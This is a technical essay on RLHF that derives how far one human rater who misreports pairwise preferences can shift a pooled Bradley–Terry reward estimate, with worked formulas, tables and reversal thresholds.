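# How far one misreporting rater can shift a pooled Bradley–Terry reward estimate

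## The pooled reward estimate and one rater's share of it

A reward model is a function that assigns any response a language model might write a number, the reward, which is supposed to be higher for responses people like better. Nobody knows how to write such a function by hand, so developers estimate it. They ask raters to pick the better of two responses to the same prompt, collect many thousands of these picks, and fit a single reward to all of them. This is the first half of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the usual way of turning human judgments into a training signal for language models.

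The standard fit ignores who gave which answer, so each comparison from a rater who answers falsely counts as much as one from an honest rater, and the false answers shift the reward. Everyone else's answers dilute this shift but don't remove it. Random errors cancel as a dataset grows, while a consistent bias shrinks only to the rater's fraction of the data, and the remaining shift can be calculated exactly. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026), a paper about people who label while distressed, considers this dilution and argues that a systematic bias can survive pooling under stated modelling assumptions, though its parameter values are illustrative and still need to be tested on data.

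### From comparisons to a reward

The link between rewards and picks is the Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 and which Ernst Zermelo had already studied in the 1920s. Each response has a positive strength s, and response A beats response B with probability s_A / (s_A + s_B). As *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains, it is common to write each strength as the exponential of an unbounded score, s = e^r. That score is the reward, and the probability becomes

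P(A beats B) = σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)).

Bradley–Terry predictions depend only on the reward gap between two responses, g = r_A − r_B. Adding 5 to every reward changes no prediction, so a single reward means nothing by itself. The gap is measured in log-odds. It is the natural logarithm of the odds that A wins, which are the probability that A wins divided by the probability that it loses. A gap of 0 means an even contest, and gaps of 1, 2 and 4 mean predicted win rates of 73, 88 and 98 per cent. Each extra unit multiplies the odds by about 2.72, but adds less and less to the probability once a response is already ahead.

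To estimate the rewards, developers look for the values that make the recorded answers most probable, which is the method of maximum likelihood. If the comparisons are independent, the log-likelihood is a sum over all of them:

log-likelihood = Σ log σ(r_winner − r_loser).

Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, write the same quantity with its sign reversed, as a loss to minimize. Suppose raters compare A with B 100 times and A wins 70. The log-likelihood of a reward gap g is then 70 log σ(g) + 30 log σ(−g), and its slope in g is 70 − 100σ(g). The slope is zero where σ(g) = 0.70, so the fitted gap is log(70/30), or about 0.85. With two responses, the fitted model reproduces the observed win rate as long as each response wins at least once. With many responses, or with a neural network that has to score new text, the fit has to accept a worse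 match on some comparisons to get a better match on others.

Developers then train the language model to write responses with high reward, usually with a penalty for moving too far from the original model. In the idealized case that Halpern and colleagues describe, the trained model gives each response its original probability times e^(βr), rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one, where r is the response's reward and β sets how strongly training favours high reward. Shifting the reward gap between two responses by δ multiplies the odds of one against the other by e^(βδ), so a small error in the reward can cause a large change in behaviour when β is large.

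### What pooling leaves out

The log-likelihood above includes the winner and loser of each comparison but not who made it. *PEBS* (Raj, 2026) describes this as dropping the annotator index. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses a more general term, hidden context, for anything that affects the answers but is not an input to the reward model, and the rater's identity is one of its main examples. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) notes that developers also train language models directly on the pooled comparisons, without a separate reward model. This method also leaves out the rater's identity.

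There is a decent case for pooling when raters differ only by chance error, because they are then interchangeable and adding more of them improves the estimate of something they all share. When raters want different things, the fit combines their conflicting preferences, and with many responses it does so much as a vote count would. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, points out that the result is then the output of an aggregation rule that depends on the sampling and the loss function, rather than a neutral measurement of "human preference".

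Pooling averages the raters' choice frequencies, not their rewards, which limits how far a rater can shift the estimate by exaggerating. Suppose two raters are equally active. One is indifferent between A and B and picks A half the time, while the other has a reward gap of 4 in A's favour and picks A 98.2 per cent of the time. Together they pick A 74.1 per cent of the time, and the fitted gap is 1.05, well short of the 2 that averaging their gaps would give. If the second rater's gap were 10 instead of 4, the fitted gap would rise only to 1.10, because that rater already picks A almost every time.

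This analysis assumes that every answer enters the pool as its own comparison. Halpern and colleagues report that many prominent deployments first reduce the answers on each pair to a majority vote. One rater then changes a label only if their answer changes the majority, so the arithmetic below does not apply.

### The share and the mixture

The misreporting rater's share, ε, is the fraction of the pooled comparisons that come from that rater. If k raters contribute the same number of comparisons, ε = 1/k, so with ten raters the share is 10 per cent. In *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025), each of k labelers answers the same number of preassigned comparisons. The share is far smaller in a dataset with many raters. Raj works with 26,876 preference pairs from 1,391 participants in PRISM, a public collection of preference judgments.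 That is about 19 pairs each, and an average share of 0.07 per cent.

A rater's share is measured in comparisons, though, and raters don't all contribute the same number. A rater who contributes ten times the average number has ten times the average share. Developers also often convert rankings into pairs, and a single ranking of six responses yields fifteen comparisons.

Now fix two responses and let A be the one the misreporting rater favours. Let p be A's win rate among the honest raters, meaning everyone else in the pool, and let q be its win rate in the misreporting rater's own answers. Then

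pooled win rate = (1 − ε)p + εq.

With p = 0.60, q = 1 and ε = 0.10, the pooled win rate is 0.54 + 0.10 = 0.64. With many pairs, the same equation holds for each, provided the rater labels pairs from the same distribution as everyone else. The equation treats the frequencies as exact, as if the pool were very large, and Siththaranjan and colleagues analyse the fit in the same limit. A finite pool adds chance variation.

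### Two baselines for the shift

The shift in the reward estimate can be measured from two baselines, which are easy to confuse. The absence baseline is the estimate from the honest raters' comparisons alone. The truthful baseline is the estimate from the full pool if the misreporting rater had answered according to their real preferences. Only the truthful baseline isolates the effect of misreporting, because a rater with unusual preferences moves the estimate away from the absence baseline even when answering truthfully.

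Kleine Buening and colleagues use the truthful baseline to test whether a method is strategyproof, meaning that no rater can gain by lying. They compare a rater's truthful labels with misreported ones while holding everyone else's data fixed. They define a misreport as answering at the frequencies a different reward would produce, and they deliberately exclude flipping individual answers after the fact. The definition here also concerns frequencies but is slightly wider, because it includes q = 1, which no finite reward produces.

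Let t be the rate at which the rater would pick A if truthful. The rater's false answers shift the pooled win rate by ε(q − p) relative to leaving the rater out, and by ε(q − t) relative to truthful answers. The table below keeps the earlier numbers (p = 0.60, q = 1, ε = 0.10) and varies only t. In every row, the fitted gap is 0.405 without the rater and 0.575 with the false answers.

| Rater's true rate for A (t) | Gap if the rater answers truthfully | Shift from the absence baseline | Shift from the truthful baseline |
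|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.532 | 0.170 | 0.043 |
| 0.60 | 0.405 | 0.170 | 0.170 |
| 0.20 | 0.241 | 0.170 | 0.334 |

A rater who prefers A but overstates that preference shifts the estimated gap by 0.170 compared with not taking part, but truthful answers would have produced three quarters of that shift. The absence and truthful baselines agree when the rater's real view matches everyone else's. In the bottom row, the rater prefers B but promotes A, perhaps for pay. Truthful answers would have reduced the gap, so the absence baseline captures only about half of the shift caused by misreporting.

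Unless otherwise stated, the derivations below measure shifts from the absence baseline, because p and q are frequencies that someone could count, while t is private to the rater.

### The reward and the predicted win rate

The same false answers can have a trivial effect on the predicted win rate and a serious one on the reward gap. For two responses, the win rate can move by at most ε, since p and q both lie between 0 and 1, but the reward gap has no such limit.

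Suppose a rater with a 1 per cent share always picks A. If the honest raters are evenly split, the predicted win rate rises from 50 to 50.5 per cent and the gap moves by 0.02. If the honest raters pick A only once in a thousand comparisons, the predicted win rate rises by about one percentage point, from 0.1 to 1.1 per cent, but the gap moves by 2.41, from −6.91 to −4.50. This shift is about 120 times the shift in the even case, and it grows without limit as p, the honest raters' rate of picking A, approaches zero.

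Policy training uses the reward, so the gap is usually the number to follow. In the idealized formula with β = 1, the shift multiplies the odds of A against B by 1.02 in the even case and by 11 in the lopsided case. A large shift need not change which response scores higher. At a gap of −4.50, the reward model still scores A far below B.

### Why a rater would misreport, and what the analysis assumes

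The simplest motive for misreporting is to offset other people's ratings. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with ratings from 0 to 10. One evaluator thinks a response deserves a 3 and expects two others to give it a 6. An honest rating of 3 would make the average 5, but the evaluator can bring it down to 4, which is closer to 3, by reporting 0.

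A rater can do something similar with comparisons. Suppose a rater with a 10 per cent share thinks A should win 62 per cent of the time, while the others pick it 60 per cent of the time. If the rater answers truthfully, the pooled win rate is 60.2 per cent. If they instead pick A 80 per cent of the time, it is exactly the 62 per cent they wanted. Kleine Buening and colleagues, who prove that two existing RLHF methods give raters an incentive to lie, also consider labelers with larger aims, such as amplifying a bias or reinforcing a narrative they favour. Rawat adds that labelers may simply be inattentive. The mixture equation also applies to a rater who clicks at random, with q = 0.5 whatever they believe.

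The analysis assumes that the rater knows roughly what the others answer. This knowledge matters to a rater with a target, but not to one who wants A as high as possible, since always picking A is then the best plan for any p. If the rater in the last example wrongly believed that the others pick A only half the time, always picking A would seem best. The pooled win rate would then be 64 per cent, slightly further from the target of 62 than if the rater had answered truthfully. Conitzer and colleagues accept that such ignorance may weaken the incentive to manipulate, but they compare relying on it to relying on obscurity for computer security.

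The rater also does not choose the pairs. Kleine Buening and colleagues likewise fix the examples in advance and let only the labels be false. A rater who could put all their comparisons on one pair would have a share of the answers on that pair much larger than ε.

Finally, nobody detects the rater and removes their answers. The fit doesn't use rater identities, so it can't flag anyone, but an operator who keeps identifiers, as PRISM does, could compare each person's answers with everyone else's before pooling them and find raters whose q is far from p. This comparison would not distinguish a rater who lies from one who sincerely disagrees, because the two can give identical answers and differ only in t.

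## Two responses: the exact shift for every share

With two responses there is only one reward gap to fit, and a single equation gives it for any share. Write m for the pooled win rate, so that m = (1 − ε)p + εq. As in the earlier example of 70 wins in 100 comparisons, the log-likelihood has zero slope where the predicted win rate, σ(g), equals the recorded one, m. This is the smallest case of a general property of Bradley–Terry fits: Butler and Whelan (2000), in *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model*, note that the likelihood equations set each competitor's expected number of wins equal to its observed number. The log-likelihood is also strictly concave, as *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (2023) points out, meaning that it curves downwards everywhere, so the point of zero slope is the maximum and there is only one. Solving σ(g)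 = m gives

fitted gap = logit((1 − ε)p + εq), where logit(m) = log(m/(1 − m)).

The shift from the absence baseline is this gap minus logit(p).

The formula is exact for any sample size if p and q are the frequencies in the records. Suppose the honest raters pick A in 45 of 90 comparisons, and the misreporting rater picks A in 10 more. A then has 55 wins and 45 losses, so the fitted gap rises from 0 to log(55/45), or about 0.201.

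### A rater who always picks A

The most a rater can do for A is to pick it every time, so that q = 1. A's pooled win rate is then p + ε(1 − p), and its loss rate is (1 − ε)(1 − p). Dividing the new odds by the honest odds, p/(1 − p), and taking the logarithm gives

shift = −log(1 − ε) + log(1 + ε(1 − p)/p).

The first term comes from A's losses. The rater never reports a loss for A, which multiplies A's loss rate by 1 − ε, whatever the honest raters think. The second term comes from A's wins, and it is large when A rarely won before.

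When the share ε is small, each logarithm is close to its leading term, so the shift is roughly ε + ε(1 − p)/p = ε/p. The slope at ε = 0 is therefore 1/p, which is 2 when the honest raters are evenly split and 100 when they pick A once in a hundred comparisons. The table compares the exact shift with the approximation ε/p.

| Share (ε) | p = 0.5: exact | p = 0.5: slope × share | p = 0.9: exact | p = 0.9: slope × share | p = 0.01: exact | p = 0.01: slope × share |
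|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.095 | 0.100 |
| 0.01 | 0.020 | 0.020 | 0.011 | 0.011 | 0.698 | 1.00 |
| 0.05 | 0.100 | 0.100 | 0.057 | 0.056 | 1.83 | 5.00 |
| 0.10 | 0.201 | 0.200 | 0.116 | 0.111 | 2.49 | 10.0 |
| 0.20 | 0.405 | 0.400 | 0.245 | 0.222 | 3.26 | 20.0 |
| 0.50 | 1.10 | 1.00 | 0.747 | 0.556 | 4.62 | 50.0 |
| 0.90 | 2.94 | 1.80 | 2.40 | 1.00 | 6.80 | 90.0 |

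At p = 0.5, the linear range, where the exact shift stays within 10 per cent of slope times share, extends to a share of about one half. It ends just under 20 per cent at p = 0.9 and before a quarter of one per cent at p = 0.01. The ranges differ because of the next term in the expansion, which makes the exact shift differ from slope times share by a relative amount of about ε(2p − 1)/(2p) for small shares. This amount is zero at p = 0.5, positive above it and strongly negative when p is small.

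Many raters have shares smaller than a quarter of one per cent. The average share in the PRISM data that Raj uses is 0.07 per cent. At that share and p = 0.01, the slope gives a shift of 0.070, and the exact shift is 0.068.

*Near-Purity Screening and Dominant-Atom Estimation in Softmax Mixtures and Their Ensembles* (2026) finds the same proportionality in softmax models, which turn scores into choice probabilities and include Bradley–Terry as the case of two options. When a fraction ε of the data comes from other components, fitting a single softmax model produces a bias proportional to ε. The bias also depends on the features of the options and on how far the contaminating frequencies are from the dominant ones, which is q − p for two responses. The p = 0.01 column shows how small ε can be when the actual shift stops being proportional to it.

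### Why the curve bends both ways

For any q, the rate at which the gap grows with the share is

d(gap)/dε = (q − p)/(m(1 − m)).

The numerator is constant, so the shape of the curve depends on the denominator, m(1 − m), which is largest at m = 1/2 and falls towards zero as m approaches 0 or 1. As the rater's share grows, m rises from p towards q, so the curve flattens (is concave) while m is below one half and steepens (is convex) once m is above it. If the honest raters already favour A or are evenly split, the curve is convex from the start, and slope times share always understates the shift.

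This is because a one-percentage-point change in win rate shifts the log-odds more near the extremes. Going from 1 to 2 per cent, or from 98 to 99, roughly doubles A's odds.

When the rater opposes a strong majority, so that p is small, the shift flattens sharply as the share grows. At moderate shares, nearly all of the shift comes from the term log(1 + ε(1 − p)/p). While ε(1 − p)/p is well below 1, the term is close to ε(1 − p)/p, so the shift grows in proportion to the share. Once ε(1 − p)/p is well above 1, the term is close to log ε plus a constant, and each doubling of the share adds about 0.7. The change happens around ε = p/(1 − p), the share at which the rater has doubled A's pooled win rate.

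For p = 0.01 that share is about 1 per cent. The rater's first percentage point of share moves the gap by 0.70, while going from 10 to 11 per cent adds only 0.10. The shift saturates in the sense that it grows less than proportionally with the share, but it has not reached a ceiling. The logarithmic range requires a fairly lopsided honest vote. At p = 0.25, p/(1 − p) is one third, and a rater with that share brings the pooled win rate to exactly one half, where the curve stops flattening.

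For large shares the other term, −log(1 − ε), dominates. A now loses only in the few remaining honest comparisons, and each tenfold cut in the honest raters' share adds about 2.3 to the gap. Raising the misreporting rater's share from 90 to 99 per cent adds between 2.3 and 2.4 in all three cases in the table. At ε = 1, A has no losses and the estimate is infinite. (The estimate is also infinite at the other end of the curve if the honest raters unanimously reject A, so that p = 0.) Butler and Whelan handle infinite estimates by reporting a fitted win probability of 1 instead of a strength.

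So one rater's influence saturates only while the rater is pulling a losing response towards even odds. When the rater extends an existing lead, each additional point of share shifts the estimate more than the last.

This unlimited growth requires q = 1. If a rater answers at the frequencies implied by a finite reward gap c, then q = σ(c), and the fitted gap is c even when that rater is the only one. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove more generally that, on any pair, a mixture of raters gives a fitted gap between the smallest and largest gaps the raters report.

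### The reversal threshold

If the honest raters prefer B, the fitted order changes when the pooled win rate of A reaches one half. Setting p + ε(1 − p) = 1/2 gives the reversal threshold for a rater who always picks A:

ε* = (1 − 2p)/(2(1 − p)), for p below one half.

The two responses tie at ε*, and any larger share puts A ahead. At p = 0.4 the threshold is 1/6. For example, if A has 40 wins and 60 losses, the rater must add 20 wins for A to tie, and those 20 are one sixth of the resulting 120 comparisons. At p = 0.25 the threshold is 1/3. It never exceeds one half, because ε* can also be written as 1/2 − p/(2(1 − p)), so a rater who supplies half the pool can at least match any majority.

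The threshold and the curve's inflection point are both at m = 1/2, so the growth of the shift slows until A catches up with B, then speeds up once A is ahead.

The size of the shift does not determine whether the order changes. At p = 0.01, a 10 per cent share moves the gap by 2.49, but a reversal needs 49.5 per cent of the pool. At p = 0.49, a 2 per cent share puts A ahead with a shift of only 0.04. Close contests are therefore the main concern for a developer who uses the reward only to rank responses, but a developer who uses its numerical value in training has reason to worry about lopsided contests too.

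A rater who picks A less consistently needs a larger share of the pool to put A ahead. If the rater picks A with probability q, the threshold is (1/2 − p)/(q − p), and a rater with q at or below one half can never put A ahead. With p = 0.4, a rater who picks A 75 per cent of the time needs about 29 per cent of the pool, compared with about 17 per cent for one who always picks A.

### Working back from a shift to a share

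The reversal threshold answers one case of a more general question: how large a share does a rater need to move the gap by a given amount η? Solving the exact formula for ε gives

ε = (e^η − 1)/(e^η + (1 − p)/p).

To add 1 to the gap, a rater needs 46 per cent of the pool at p = 0.5, 61 per cent at p = 0.9 and 1.7 per cent at p = 0.01. Setting η to the honest raters' lead for B, log((1 − p)/p), gives the reversal threshold.

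Ke and Avella Medina (2026), in *The Threshold Breakdown Point*, study the corresponding quantity for a broad class of estimators. Their threshold breakdown point is the smallest fraction of a sample that someone must alter to move an estimate by a prescribed amount. They offer it as a less pessimistic alternative to the classical breakdown point, which is the smallest fraction that could move the estimate arbitrarily far. The classical measure is of little use for a rater who only adds picks of A, because such a rater would have to supply the entire pool to make the gap infinite but can do damage that matters with a far smaller share.

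Their definition allows a stronger attack than misreporting. An attacker who can alter any records will turn A's losses into wins, and each change narrows the margin by two votes. At p = 0.4, altering 10 records in 100 produces a tie, so the threshold is 10 per cent instead of 16.7. A misreporting rater can't choose which honest answers to overwrite, because their pairs are drawn like everyone else's.

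An operator usually sees the pooled result and wants to know what the honest raters think. *Robust Estimation and Inference with Categorical Data* (2024) defines a critical fraction for this purpose, the smallest contamination that can make one model's frequencies match another's. For two responses and a pooled win rate m above the honest rate p, it is (m − p)/(1 − p). If A wins 64 per cent of comparisons, the pooled fit is the same whether every rater picks A at that rate or honest raters pick A at p = 0.60 and one rater with a 10 per cent share always picks A.

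If the operator knows only that one rater supplied 10 per cent of this pool, the honest win rate could be anywhere from 60 per cent, if that rater always picked A, to 71 per cent, if they always picked B. The fitted gap is 0.575, but the honest gap could be anywhere from 0.405 to 0.901. The range extends further above the fitted gap than below it because the pool favours A, and the logit curve gets steeper as the win rate rises above 50 per cent.

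### The ceiling in claimed strength

A rater with a fixed share can try to gain influence by claiming a stronger preference. Suppose the rater answers as if the gap between A and B were c, so that q = σ(c). As c increases, q approaches 1 and the shift approaches that of a rater who always picks A. The table shows this for a 10 per cent share.

| Claimed gap (c) | Rater's win rate for A (q) | Shift at p = 0.5 | Shift at p = 0.01 |
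|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0 | 1.83 |
| 1 | 0.731 | 0.092 | 2.18 |
| 2 | 0.881 | 0.153 | 2.37 |
| 4 | 0.982 | 0.193 | 2.48 |
| 10 | 0.99995 | 0.201 | 2.49 |
| No limit | 1 | 0.201 | 2.49 |

When the honest raters are evenly split, claiming a gap of 4 produces 96 per cent of the largest possible shift. Claiming a gap of 10 or 1,000 adds at most the remaining 4 per cent, so the misreporting rater would need a larger share to shift the estimate much further.

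Wojtowicz and colleagues model a rater whose welfare rises whenever the trained model picks that rater's preferred response more often. They show that exaggerating a preference always helps such a rater. A slightly larger exaggeration always does slightly better, so no finite one is optimal, but the gains approach a limit that no finite reward attains. A rater aiming for a particular win rate, like the one in the earlier example who wanted exactly 62 per cent, would stop short of that limit. They also consider raters whose truthful answers are already deterministic. These raters have no room to exaggerate, and in this deterministic limit pooled fitting becomes strategyproof.

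In the p = 0.01 column, a rater who picks at random (a claimed gap of 0) shifts the gap by 1.83, which is 73 per cent of what a determined promoter of A could achieve. Honest raters would pick A one time in a hundred, but this rater picks it half the time, which raises A's pooled win rate from 1 to 5.9 per cent. When honest raters overwhelmingly agree, carelessness can distort the gap nearly as much as deliberate lying, so a large shift is weak evidence about the rater's motives.

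### The same share against the truthful baseline

All these shifts use the absence baseline. From the truthful baseline, the shift for a rater who always picks A, but whose true rate is t, is

logit((1 − ε)p + ε) − logit((1 − ε)p + εt).

The next table repeats the 10 per cent row of the first one for three values of t.

| Baseline | p = 0.5 | p = 0.9 | p = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater absent | 0.201 | 0.116 | 2.49 |
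| Truthful rater, t = 0.9 | 0.040 | 0.116 | 0.107 |
| Truthful rater, t = 0.5 | 0.201 | 0.498 | 0.668 |
| Truthful rater, t = 0.1 | 0.361 | 0.797 | 1.84 |

The change is most striking at p = 0.01. A rater who truly picks A 90 per cent of the time moves the gap by 2.39 when answering honestly, and lying adds 0.107. Nearly all of the 2.49 shift therefore comes from including a rater with a minority opinion. If the rater's true rate is 0.1, much closer to the majority's, lying accounts for 1.84 of the 2.49.

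At p = 0.9 the absence baseline can mislead in the opposite direction, by understating the rater's effect. Constant picks of A shift the gap only slightly from where it would be without the rater, since the honest raters mostly pick A anyway. But if the rater truly prefers B and would honestly have picked A only one time in ten, the shift measured from those honest answers is 0.797, almost seven times as large. Most of it comes from the absence of the rater's honest picks of B.

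The choice of baseline also affects whether a reversal is attributed to the lie. When p = 0.4, a rater who always picks A produces a tie at a share of 16.7 per cent. If the rater's true rate is 0.9, truthful answers would produce a tie at 20 per cent, so lying decides the order only for shares between those two values. If the true rate is 0.2, truthful answers would never put A ahead, so the lie causes any reversal.

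## Many responses: choice frequencies move in proportion to the share

With two responses, the pooled win rate changes linearly with the rater's share, and the reward gap curves only because it is the logit of that rate. With many responses, an average over all the pairs still changes linearly, and the fit can match that average while getting the win rate wrong on every pair.

### What the fit matches

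Suppose each response has a list of numerical features and its reward is a weighted sum of them, with weights θ. For any pair, the feature difference x is the first response's features minus the second's. The reward gap is θ·x, and under the model the first response wins with probability σ(θ·x). Giving each response a separate reward is a special case, in which every response has one feature of its own and θ is the list of rewards.

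Let m(x) be the pooled win rate on a pair. The average log-likelihood is the average over pairs of

m(x) log σ(θ·x) + (1 − m(x)) log σ(−θ·x),

and its slope in θ is the average of (m(x) − σ(θ·x))x. At the maximum the slope is zero, so

average of σ(θ·x)x = average of m(x)x.

The left side contains the predicted frequencies and the right side the recorded ones. On every pair m(x) = (1 − ε)p(x) + εq(x), so the right side equals

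(1 − ε) × average of p(x)x + ε × average of q(x)x.

This is exactly linear in ε for any number of responses or features. Any nonlinearity in ε in the fitted reward comes from solving the left side for θ.

When each response has its own reward, the condition reduces to the one in the last section, that each response's predicted win total equals its recorded win total. The table shows an example with three responses, in which the honest raters compare every pair equally often.

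| Pair | Honest win rate | Fitted win rate |
|---|---|---|
| B against A | 60% | 53.4% |
| B against C | 60% | 66.6% |
| A against C | 70% | 63.4% |

No set of rewards reproduces all three honest rates. B beats A and C equally often, which would require A and C to have equal rewards, but A beats C 70 per cent of the time. The fit misses each pair's rate by 6.6 percentage points but matches each response's total. For example, B's two rates add up to 120 per cent in both columns.

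The fitted rewards depend on the raters' answers only through each response's total wins. *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* derives the model from this property, and Hamilton, Tawn and Firth credit the derivation to Bühlmann and Huber (1963). Some false answers therefore have no effect. Suppose a rater's true answers are A over B, B over C and C over A, and the rater reverses all three. Each response still gets one win from this rater, so the fitted rewards don't change.

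### A random rater for each query

Wojtowicz and colleagues use the matching condition to derive a result about how a deployed system affects people's welfare. For queries that offer a choice between two actions, they define the impact of weights θ as the average of (σ(θ·x) − ½)x over the queries the system receives in deployment. Apart from the constant ½, this is the left side of the matching condition. They assume that each person's utility is linear in the same features. A person's welfare, relative to a system that chooses at random, is then the dot product of that person's weights and the impact.

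Their Theorem 1 shows that two values of the weights θ produce the same impact only if they give the same reward gaps on every deployment query. The map from weights to impacts and its inverse are both smooth. No impact is longer than half the average length of x, but the weights are unbounded, and an impact approaches the edge of its possible range only as the weights become infinite. A rater with share ε can therefore move the impact by at most ε times the average length of x, but near the edge even a small movement can require a large change in θ.

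By Proposition 4, if the training queries have the same distribution as the deployment queries, the system fitted to the pooled data has the same impact as one that picks a rater at random for each query and follows that rater's choice. A rater with a 5 per cent share has the same average effect as someone who decides one query in twenty. This equivalence holds on average but can fail on individual queries. In the three-response example, a randomly chosen honest rater picks B over A 60 per cent of the time, while the fitted system does so 53.4 per cent of the time.

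The matching condition doesn't depend on what the raters want. The step from impact to welfare requires linear utilities, and the query distribution must be shared because the fit matches frequencies only on the pairs in its training data. Both conditions are hard to meet for a language model. Wojtowicz and colleagues acknowledge that the query distribution may be unknown, and that their guarantees become approximate if training also changes the features. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) cites Dai and Fleisig's related concern that a language model's outputs form a vast structured space rather than a fixed list of candidates, and that the model changes while developers collect the data.

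Corollary 1 simplifies the random-rater description in the limit where every rater always picks the option they prefer. If each rater's share is also the same on every query, the pooled fit has the same average effect as a random dictatorship, which draws one rater with probability proportional to their share and gives that rater their ideal system.

Corollary 4 bounds the distance from that limit when raters still make random errors. As a fraction of the average length of x, the distance is at most the share-weighted average of e^(−g), where g is a rater's smallest reward gap on any deployment query. The bound is 1.8 per cent if every rater's smallest gap is 4, but 90 per cent if it is 0.1, which restricts almost nothing. Real raters probably find at least a few queries close to a tie, so the bound is likely to be loose even where the approximation is good.

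### Sampling answers and maximizing the reward

Whether a small share has a small effect depends on how the system uses the reward. Suppose it chooses between the two options in each query at random, using the fitted probabilities. Under the conditions of Proposition 4, its impact moves in a straight line from the honest raters' impact towards the misreporting rater's as the share ε grows. Each person's welfare also changes linearly with ε, since welfare is linear in the impact. Raising the share from 4 to 5 per cent therefore has the same effect as raising it from 0 to 1 per cent.

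A system that always returns the response with the highest fitted reward keeps returning the same one until another's reward overtakes it, and then switches completely. The usual training of language models falls somewhere between these cases. In the idealized formula from the first section, if two responses start equally likely, the trained model picks A with probability σ(βg), where g is the reward gap. At β = 1 this is the fitted probability. As β increases, the choice approaches strict maximization. With a gap of 0.1, the model picks A 52 per cent of the time at β = 1 and 88 per cent at β = 20.

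### Average win rates and the fitted order

To find out when two rewards cross, suppose there are K responses and raters compare every pair equally often. Let S_A be A's average win rate against the other K − 1 responses. Frauen, Deviyani and colleagues (2026), in *Nonparametric LLM Evaluation from Preference Data*, call this the Borda score. The name comes from a voting rule in which candidates earn points according to their place on each ballot. In the pool,

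S_A = (1 − ε) × honest score + ε × score in the rater's answers,

so every score moves linearly with the share. Measured from the truthful baseline, the score shifts by ε times the difference between the rater's reported and true scores for A.

The rewards do not move linearly, but their order always matches the order of the scores. To see why, define W(t) as the sum of σ(t − r_C) over all K responses C. For t = r_A, this sum includes A's comparison with itself, which contributes σ(0) = ½. The matching condition then becomes

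W(r_A) = (K − 1)S_A + ½.

The function W is the same for every response and always increases with t, so a response with a higher score must have a higher reward.

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove this for pools where the answers depend on hidden context, such as who the rater is. They assume unlimited data, pairs drawn uniformly at random and a reward function that can take any values. They also show that the result still holds with a penalty on large rewards. They credit Rajkumar and Agarwal (2014) with similar results that don't consider hidden context. Without hidden context, a Bradley–Terry fit ranks teams by their won-lost records when the schedule is balanced, which Butler and Whelan call a familiar result.

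A synthetic experiment by Siththaranjan and colleagues shows how far this order can be from the order of average utilities. Each alternative is a number a between 0 and 1. Its utility is a if a is below 0.8. From 0.8 upwards, its utility is 2a or zero with equal probability, as if two equally active groups of raters disagreed about it. The average utility is therefore always a, and the best alternative on average is a = 1. But the average win rate rises to about 0.9 just below a = 0.8 and then drops to about 0.45. Ordinary preference learning produced rewards that closely followed the win rates rather than the average utilities.

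### The reversal threshold with many responses

Suppose the honest raters give B a higher score than A, with a score gap of G, while the misreporting rater's answers put A ahead of B by G′. The pooled gap in B's favour is (1 − ε)G − εG′, which is zero at

ε* = G/(G + G′).

For two responses and a rater who always picks A, G = 1 − 2p and G′ = 1, which gives the threshold from the previous section. The largest possible G′ is 1 for any number of responses. A rater reaches it by always picking A and never picking B, even against responses the rater thinks are worse than B.

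In the three-response example, the honest scores are 0.60 for B, 0.55 for A and 0.35 for C, so G = 0.05. The table lists the threshold for three ways of answering.

| Rater's answers | A's score from the rater | B's score from the rater | G′ | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A over B, A over C, B over C | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 9.1% |
| A over B, A over C, C over B | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 | 4.8% |
| A against B as the honest raters answer; A over C, C over B | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 11.1% |

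If the rater truly ranks the responses A, B, C, the answers in the top row are truthful, and they put A first once the share exceeds 9.1 per cent. Lying only about B and C roughly halves that threshold. In the bottom row, the rater agrees with the honest raters about A and B but still reverses the pooled order of those two responses by answering falsely about C. An operator who checked only this rater's comparisons of A with B would find nothing unusual.

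If A and B were the only responses, B's 60 per cent win rate would give a threshold of 16.7 per cent. Adding C reduces the threshold to 4.8 per cent, because C brings A's and B's honest scores closer together and gives the rater another way to lower B's score.

When the rater in the middle row has a 5 per cent share, A scores 0.5725 and B scores 0.570, so A has the highest fitted reward. Yet B still wins 57 per cent of its pooled comparisons against each of A and C, which makes it the Condorcet winner, the option that beats every other one head to head. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* notes that a Borda rule can fail to choose the Condorcet winner, and that standard reward fitting inherits this flaw. Here a single rater causes this failure without changing the majority on any pair. A system that maximizes the reward switches from always returning B to always returning A.

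Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that Borda voting gives participants a reason to misreport, while Wojtowicz and colleagues find pooled fitting strategyproof when raters are deterministic. The two results are compatible because they concern different uses of the reward. In a system that samples, picking C over B makes C win more often on queries that offer both, which hurts a rater who prefers B. In a system that returns only the top response from a fixed list, once A is first, the order of B and C doesn't affect the output, so misreporting it doesn't hurt the rater.

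Long lists of responses also tend to have small score gaps. If 50 responses have honest scores evenly spaced between 0.25 and 0.75, neighbours differ by about 0.01, and a rater with just over 1 per cent of the pool can swap any two neighbours. To move the bottom response past the top one, the rater would need a third of the pool.

### Equally good responses

Although more responses can make reversals easier, they don't necessarily make the shift in the reward larger. Suppose the honest raters find all K responses equally good, and the misreporting rater always picks A but is indifferent among the others. A's pooled win rate against every other response is (1 + ε)/2. These rates fit the Bradley–Terry model exactly, so A's lead over each of the others is

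shift = log((1 + ε)/(1 − ε)),

whatever K is. A 10 per cent share gives 0.201, the same as with two responses.

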